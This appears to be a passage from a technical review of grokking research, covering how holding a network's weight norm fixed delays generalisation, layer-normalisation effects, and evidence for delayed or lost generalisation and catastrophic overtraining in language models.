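Networks generalised at all four norms, so 54.6 is the value the norm has usually fallen to by the time an unclamped network generalises, not a threshold. At the highest norm, a few runs at two of the learning rates had not finished by step 30,000. At the lowest learning rate, no network with that norm generalised before step 20,000, where an earlier experiment by the same team had stopped. The team had concluded from that experiment that a high norm prevents grokking.

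At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value made generalisation take 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold made generalisation 1.7 to 3.2 times faster. If only the effective learning rate mattered, a 53% increase in the learning rate would cancel the increase in norm. At the highest norm, even an eightfold increase fell far short of cancelling it. The effective learning rate may still determine whether features change at all, but it doesn't explain most of the effect here.

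A finer set of runs gave an exponential law. With r for the held norm divided by the usual norm, the time to generalise was proportional to

e^(7.64r)

for values of r from 0.85 to 1.25. An extra 9% of norm doubles the time. For four values of p between 41 and 71, the number in the exponent ranged from 7.1 to 7.9. By this law, the 15% variation that Manir and Rupa found would correspond to a threefold difference in time, so it is not strong evidence for a threshold either.

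In Omnigrok's formula, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the starting norm. This is compatible with the exponential law, because the formula applies when weight decay can reduce the norm. Under the clamp, rescaling restores whatever weight decay removes, so the network has to learn the rule without its norm shrinking. Truong and colleagues have not derived the exponential law from theory.

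Rescaling the weights once had little effect on when networks generalised. Truong and colleagues changed the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value and then let it vary freely. Training soon restored the norm, and the median time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. A network that started with unusually small weights also generalised at about the normal time. These results weaken the comparison by Minegishi and colleagues, which controlled only the starting norm.

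The repeated rescaling might itself cause the delay. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, a follow-up by the lead researcher, tests this by continuing training from a single state saved at step 800, with the norm held at different values. The network took a median of 7,200 further steps to generalise when the norm was held at its step-800 value, 24,162 when it was held 15% higher, and 1,525 when it was held 13% lower. The rescaling procedure was the same each time, so the difference comes from the norm.

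Truong and colleagues also say that no strength of weight decay can reproduce the slow runs at high norms. But the networks they compared all had λ of 1 or more. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that unclamped networks with λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, which matches the clamp at 1.15. Weak weight decay may therefore produce at least some of the same delay.

### Where the law breaks down

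If its weight norm is too small, a network can fail to generalise in the time available. With p = 31 and the norm held at 0.85 of its usual value, networks memorised their training pairs, but their test accuracy rose very slowly.

At high weight norms, the time to generalise first seemed to grow more slowly than the law predicts. At 1.30 times the usual norm, networks generalised in about 70% of the predicted time for p = 59. For p = 41, they took about 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000.

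Rounding errors may have caused this flattening. In the follow-up, networks held at 1.15 times the usual norm took about as long to generalise with 64-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks generalised after about 25,400 steps, but by then the calculated probability of the right answer had rounded to exactly 1 for 31% of the training pairs. The law predicts about 26,000 steps, but the 64-bit networks had not generalised after 60,000, so their delay grew faster than exponentially.

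This also weakens the claim that networks generalise at any fixed norm. The evidence is secure only up to about 1.15 times the usual norm, because the follow-up didn't repeat the runs at 1.30 times with 64-bit numbers. Truong and colleagues leave open whether there is a norm above which a network never generalises.

The law also holds only partly for other tasks. On sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Merrill and colleagues used, weight decay again determined the norm at which networks generalised. But that norm also changed with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay. Truong and colleagues suggest that sparse parity has generalising solutions at many norms, whereas modular addition has essentially one.

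### Logits as the main route

The follow-up also separates the weight norm from the size of the logits by dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before calculating the loss. This shrinks the logits used in the loss without changing the weights.

With cross-entropy and p = 59, networks at the usual norm generalised after 3,675 steps, while networks held at 1.15 times that norm took 12,600. A temperature of 1.5 returned the larger networks' logits to about their usual size and cut the time to 4,700 steps. The follow-up estimates that restoring the logits exactly would remove 83% of the added delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. The networks still took around 200 steps to memorise their pairs, so the temperature was not just speeding up all of training.

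This fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that very large logits can stop a network from learning. Weight norm causes the delay in these experiments, in the sense that changing the norm changes the delay. But an experimenter can undo most of the effect without changing the norm.

With squared error, the same increase in norm made generalisation only 1.7 to 1.9 times slower. Larger logits can't explain this slowdown, because the targets fix the logits' size. Omnigrok's main MNIST experiment used squared error, so something else must explain the effect of large weights there. The change from fixed to learned features might explain it, but the follow-up doesn't test this.

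### What layer normalisation changes

Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the values passing through the network to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before this step barely changes the step's output, so the total weight norm is a poor indicator of how the network behaves.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation and recorded its weight norm when it generalised. The total norm varied by 15–17% across training set sizes, while the norm of the last matrix, which turns the internal values into logits, varied by only 3–5%. Holding that matrix above its usual norm at most doubled the time to generalisation, and doing the same to an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

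Without layer normalisation, the transformer was even more sensitive to the clamp than the simpler network. The median time rose about a hundredfold, from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 73,966 at 1.15 times. The exponent was roughly twice as large as before.

Layer normalisation also reversed Lyle and colleagues' result. Resetting the weights to their starting norm helped networks without layer normalisation to generalise, but networks with it never generalised after the reset. Lyle and colleagues' explanation is that layer normalisation enlarges the inputs to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token counts. Attention then concentrates on too few tokens and becomes hard to train. A network whose norm can change may shrink the attention weights to compensate, but a network with a fixed norm can't. Networks with a fixed norm generalised again when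 the researchers applied weight decay to the layer normalisation's scale settings.

### The right arm of the U

The clamp results change how to interpret the U-shaped test loss in the LU account. Each point on that curve should come from a network that has finished training at its norm. If the time to generalise grows exponentially with the norm, training on the right arm may have stopped before the network generalised. For the network with p = 59, the exponential law would give about 8.5 million steps to generalise at twice the usual norm. Nobody has tested the law that far, but if it holds, an experiment could easily miss late generalisation.

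There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. If rescaling a network's weights only rescales its logits, then at a very large norm the classifier with the largest margin has the lowest cross-entropy loss. Weight decay also favours this kind of solution late in training. If the solution generalises when weight decay finds it, it should get the same test answers right at a large norm, though its test loss might still be high because of overconfident mistakes. A high error rate on the right arm would then mean that training had not reached the lowest loss.

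It is uncertain how much of the arm this explains. The clamp experiments used small algorithmic tasks with exact rules, and norm had a weaker effect with squared error. None of them held a network at a large norm on MNIST long enough to show whether its test error would eventually fall. If networks above some norm never generalise in practice, part of the arm would remain however long the experiment lasted.

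### Matching the norm of another run

Another way to test the norm's role is to copy its history from one run to another. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) first trained transformers without layer normalisation on 30% of the pairs in addition mod 97. Howe added a second training objective that rewarded a network for representing pairs with the same answer similarly. The norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs. When the objective grouped the pairs at random instead, none of 20 generalised.

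Howe then repeated 15 runs that had used the correct grouping, this time with ordinary training. Each repeat started from the same weights, used the same data, and was forced to match the original run's weight norm at every epoch. None of the 15 new networks generalised. Some of the original runs had also failed to generalise, but one had done so in 9,800 epochs, twice as fast as ordinary training.

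The second objective therefore did not work through its effect on the norm. The norm can still matter in ordinary training. The 15 networks developed enormous logits and stopped learning, much as we would expect from the clamp experiments for such large norms. In the original runs, the second objective kept the logits small, which may be why the same norms did less harm.

Howe also combined the second objective with a clamp at a norm of 45. All ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6-fold over ordinary training. Because the objective stayed on, the clamp alone may not account for all of the speed-up. Two other ways of restraining the norm kept it at about 56 and 57, but one gave a 6.6-fold speed-up and the other only 2.8-fold. The typical norm during training evidently does not determine the delay by itself.

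*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, which shares some authors with the clamp study, looks for a signal that tracks generalisation more closely than the weight norm does. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal values vary in different directions. It is 1 if they vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one. The team trained transformers on 20% of the pairs in addition mod 97. In all ten runs, the entropy fell sharply before test accuracy rose, with an average gap of about 1,000 steps. The norm rose and then levelled off, and it was a poor guide to how much training remained before the network generalised.

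To slow the fall in entropy, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's internal values into each example during training. The average time to generalise rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. When they repeated this while rescaling the weights to follow the norms of ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks generalised, after an average of 22,664 steps. A difference in norm can't explain this delay, so the researchers conclude that entropy is the main driver.

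The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Mixing examples also obscures the information the network needs to find the right answer, which could slow learning whatever happens to the entropy. In other tests, entropy fell in simpler networks that never generalised. A fall in entropy is therefore a useful sign that a transformer is about to grok, but the evidence that it causes grokking is weaker.

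### Raising the norm after generalisation

The norm clamp experiments always start the clamp before the network generalises, so they measure how long it takes to generalise and can't show whether it would continue to do so. None of the studies discussed here deliberately raises the norm of a network that has already generalised.

Scaling up the weights once would be a weak test, because a ReLU network without biases would still give the same answers. With weight decay, further training would probably bring the norm back down, as it did after the single rescaling. The experimenter would have to hold the norm high during further training.

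The closest evidence suggests that the weight norm can grow without harming generalisation. When Notsawo and colleagues trained networks with penalties other than weight decay, the norm tended to keep growing after the networks had generalised, and test accuracy did not fall. But they did not set out to raise the norm, and the other penalties may have protected the solution. In their experiments on anti-grokking with MNIST, Prakash and Martin saw the norm rise both while test accuracy improved and while it fell.

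One experiment that would help settle the question is to take a network that has grokked modular addition, hold it at 1.15 times its norm, and train it for much longer than the roughly 13,000 steps a network needs to generalise at that norm. If it stayed accurate, that would suggest that a high norm slows learning of the rule but doesn't make a network lose the rule once learned.

The other experiment would repeat the MNIST run without weight decay and hold the norm at its value from the point of peak accuracy. If test accuracy still collapsed over the following nine million steps, growth in the total norm could not be the cause. A few extreme weights could still be the cause, because some weights can grow while the total norm stays fixed, as long as others shrink.

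## Do these reversals occur in larger models?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that learned a table of sums or a thousand images. Language models show some delayed generalisation, but the delays are shorter and patchier than in modular arithmetic. Longer training can also make a model lose some of its abilities, although the known cases differ from both ungrokking and anti-grokking. Researchers have barely tested whether weight norm explains either effect in larger models.

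### The sceptical case

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is not a practical concern when training advanced models. It appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. On images and text, researchers have mostly produced it by making the starting weights much larger, as Zhu and colleagues did with film reviews.

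Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is useful for testing general theories of deep learning. The objections they answer concern the purpose of research, such as whether curiosity justifies studying a phenomenon. Two studies of language models provide the best replies to their factual claim.

### Delays during pre-training

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It usually sees each text only about once, so it has no small training set that it could fit perfectly while failing on everything else. Researchers looking for grokking therefore need a different way to separate memorising from generalising.

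In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

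The researchers found no single moment at which the whole of OLMoE grokked. But they also grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and matched the texts with similar questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many "experts", and during the delay it began to send different texts through more similar sequences of experts.

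Part of this result follows from the method. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly every time, so accuracy in each group had to rise by that checkpoint. They also focused on questions that the model had mastered by the end of pre-training, so their analysis would miss any ability it gained and then lost. A low loss doesn't prove memorisation either because, as they acknowledge, a model can predict a text well by combining things it learned from other texts.

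Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training before each test makes it unclear how much pre-training alone contributed. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. Then, without further training, they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to its ungrammatical counterpart, "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated the sentence pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not.

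The 60-million-parameter model took 100 to 900 fewer steps to reach 80% accuracy on pairs with seen phrases than on the others. This held for five kinds of grammar, chosen from 67 datasets. Most of the rest were unsuitable because the model learned them too early or not well enough, and one suitable dataset showed no lag. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce the lag, but they don't control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway. A phrase counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if only after the model had learned the pair.

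These studies suggest that some delay can occur in ordinary pre-training. But a lag of a few hundred steps in reaching 80% is much less extreme than perfect training accuracy with test accuracy near chance. Song and Ye describe a race between memorising and generalising. If their account applies to language models, the huge training sets would work against a long delay, but they tested it only on modular division.

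### In-context learning that fades

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that this ability can appear during training and later disappear.

They gave a 12-layer transformer eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either copy the label from a matching example or recall it from its weights. To find out which it was doing, they reassigned the labels at random in a separate test, where remembered labels were useless and guessing would score 50%.

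Accuracy on this test rose and then gradually fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Making the transformer deeper did not prevent the decline, but making it wider or using more kinds of character slowed the decline. Accuracy also rose and then fell when they replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA language models, but they did not test a full language model.

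A penalty on the squared weights, which works much like weight decay, stopped the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained. They infer that copying a label requires a smaller weight norm than remembering all the labels, an argument close to circuit efficiency. But the total norm can't be the full explanation, because weight decay helped when applied to the image-processing layers or to the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store facts, but not when applied to the attention layers alone.

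Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking. It resembles anti-grokking in that nobody removes any data and training accuracy stays perfect. But accuracy falls on a test with reassigned labels, which measures a different skill from the training task. With the original labels, the transformer still answers correctly and slowly gets better at recalling them without a matching example. Weight decay also has the opposite effect here to its effect in misgrokking, where it causes the harmful switch.

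According to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning gives way to a hybrid strategy, in which the context determines which labels are possible and the weights determine which of them is chosen. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), a solution that fits the training data better slowly replaces one that works better on unfamiliar data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes such changes to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity.

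Longer training can also make a model switch to in-context learning rather than away from it. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), in-context learning faded on a character-recognition task. On a curve-fitting task, however, the model first relied on what it had stored in its weights and learned from context only much later, as in grokking.

### Harm from longer pre-training

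After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect the paper calls catastrophic overtraining.

The main example is OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it kept improving as its pre-training data grew from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as the science questions in ARC. It performed about as well as a version pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

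| Model | Largest amount of pre-training data tested | Tokens per parameter | Did more pre-training worsen the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 128 billion tokens | About 4,300 | Yes, on several tasks |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion tokens | About 3,000 | Yes, beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |
| OLMo-7B | 3 trillion tokens | About 430 | No |

The larger model may be immune, or it may not have been trained on enough data for the problem to appear. If the problem depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which nobody has shown, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the point where the problem began in OLMo-1B.

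The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one pre-training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in data. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by pre-training models with 15 to 90 million parameters and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions more in models that had trained longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect, which they call progressive sensitivity. At first, the benefit of more pre-training outweighs the extra damage, but eventually the damage grows faster than the benefit.

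They also show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise of size γ is then added to every weight, the feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 but adds 0.15, so learning that feature increases the noisy network's loss.

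This harm differs from anti-grokking because it appears only after fine-tuning, and the model does not get worse as pre-training continues. It differs from ungrokking because fine-tuning introduces new material, whereas ungrokking requires only the removal of old examples. The theory behind ungrokking also relies on weight decay, which Springer and colleagues did not use during fine-tuning. The harm most closely resembles catastrophic forgetting that longer pre-training makes worse.

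### Weight norm or sharpness?

In the two-layer linear network, weight norm explains its sensitivity to noise. Each new feature adds 2σ to the squared norm, so the total damage from noise is dγ² times the squared norm, plus a constant. Real language models are more complicated, partly because layer normalisation makes the total norm a poor guide to a transformer's behaviour.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) propose a different explanation based on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Lowering the learning rate during pre-training raises the stability limit on curvature, letting the model settle in a sharper region. Fine-tuning then changes its internal features more. They also found, in four models with about a billion parameters each, that fine-tuning at a higher learning rate caused more forgetting,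 even when the models reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data.

Springer and colleagues had already concluded that sharpness was not a sufficient explanation. Curvature predicted the damage from small changes to the weights but greatly underestimated the damage from larger ones. Their smaller models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pre-training were still more sensitive. That doesn't rule out Rofin and colleagues' explanation, because a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

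Weight decay during pre-training may help. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pre-trained with stronger weight decay performed better after fine-tuning, across a range of fine-tuning settings. Smaller weights may explain this, but weight decay also changes other things, including how far each training step rotates the weights. Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in smaller models that they had pre-trained with λ = 0.1, so ordinary weight decay does not prevent it.

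### The gpt-oss spectra

Prakash and Martin suggest that some large language models already show signs of anti-grokking. They examined gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and found that an unusual number of layers had a tail exponent below 2, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. They say the models also contain correlation traps, but do not show them.

This is weak evidence of lost generalisation. Prakash and Martin did not measure either model's accuracy, and they examined only the finished weights, so they cannot tell whether an earlier version generalised better. Their plot includes no other language models for comparison. The exponent is also an inconsistent warning sign, because it rose when their modular addition transformer declined. The small GPT-2-style model in their later paper is more relevant to language models, because they measured a fall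 in its test accuracy.

### What carries over from small networks

Figures from the small experiments don't transfer to large models. A critical size of 2,000 sums can't be used to estimate how much text a language model needs. Language models also don't go through their pre-training text two million times without weight decay, as the MNIST network did with its images.

The small networks show that several solutions can fit the same training data, and that training can switch between them without changing training accuracy. The same thing happened in somewhat larger transformers in the experiments on in-context learning. Developers therefore can't rely on training loss to check whether an ability has survived. They need to keep testing it on examples where a general rule and a memorised answer give different results.

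Ungrokking seems more likely during fine-tuning than during pre-training, because fine-tuning datasets are small and models often go through them several times. To look for it, one could take a language model that has learned a grammatical rule and continue training it, with weight decay, on a small set of sentences that all follow the rule. Ungrokking, unlike ordinary forgetting, should make accuracy on other sentences collapse when the number of training sentences falls below a threshold, and this threshold should not depend on the weight decay strength λ.
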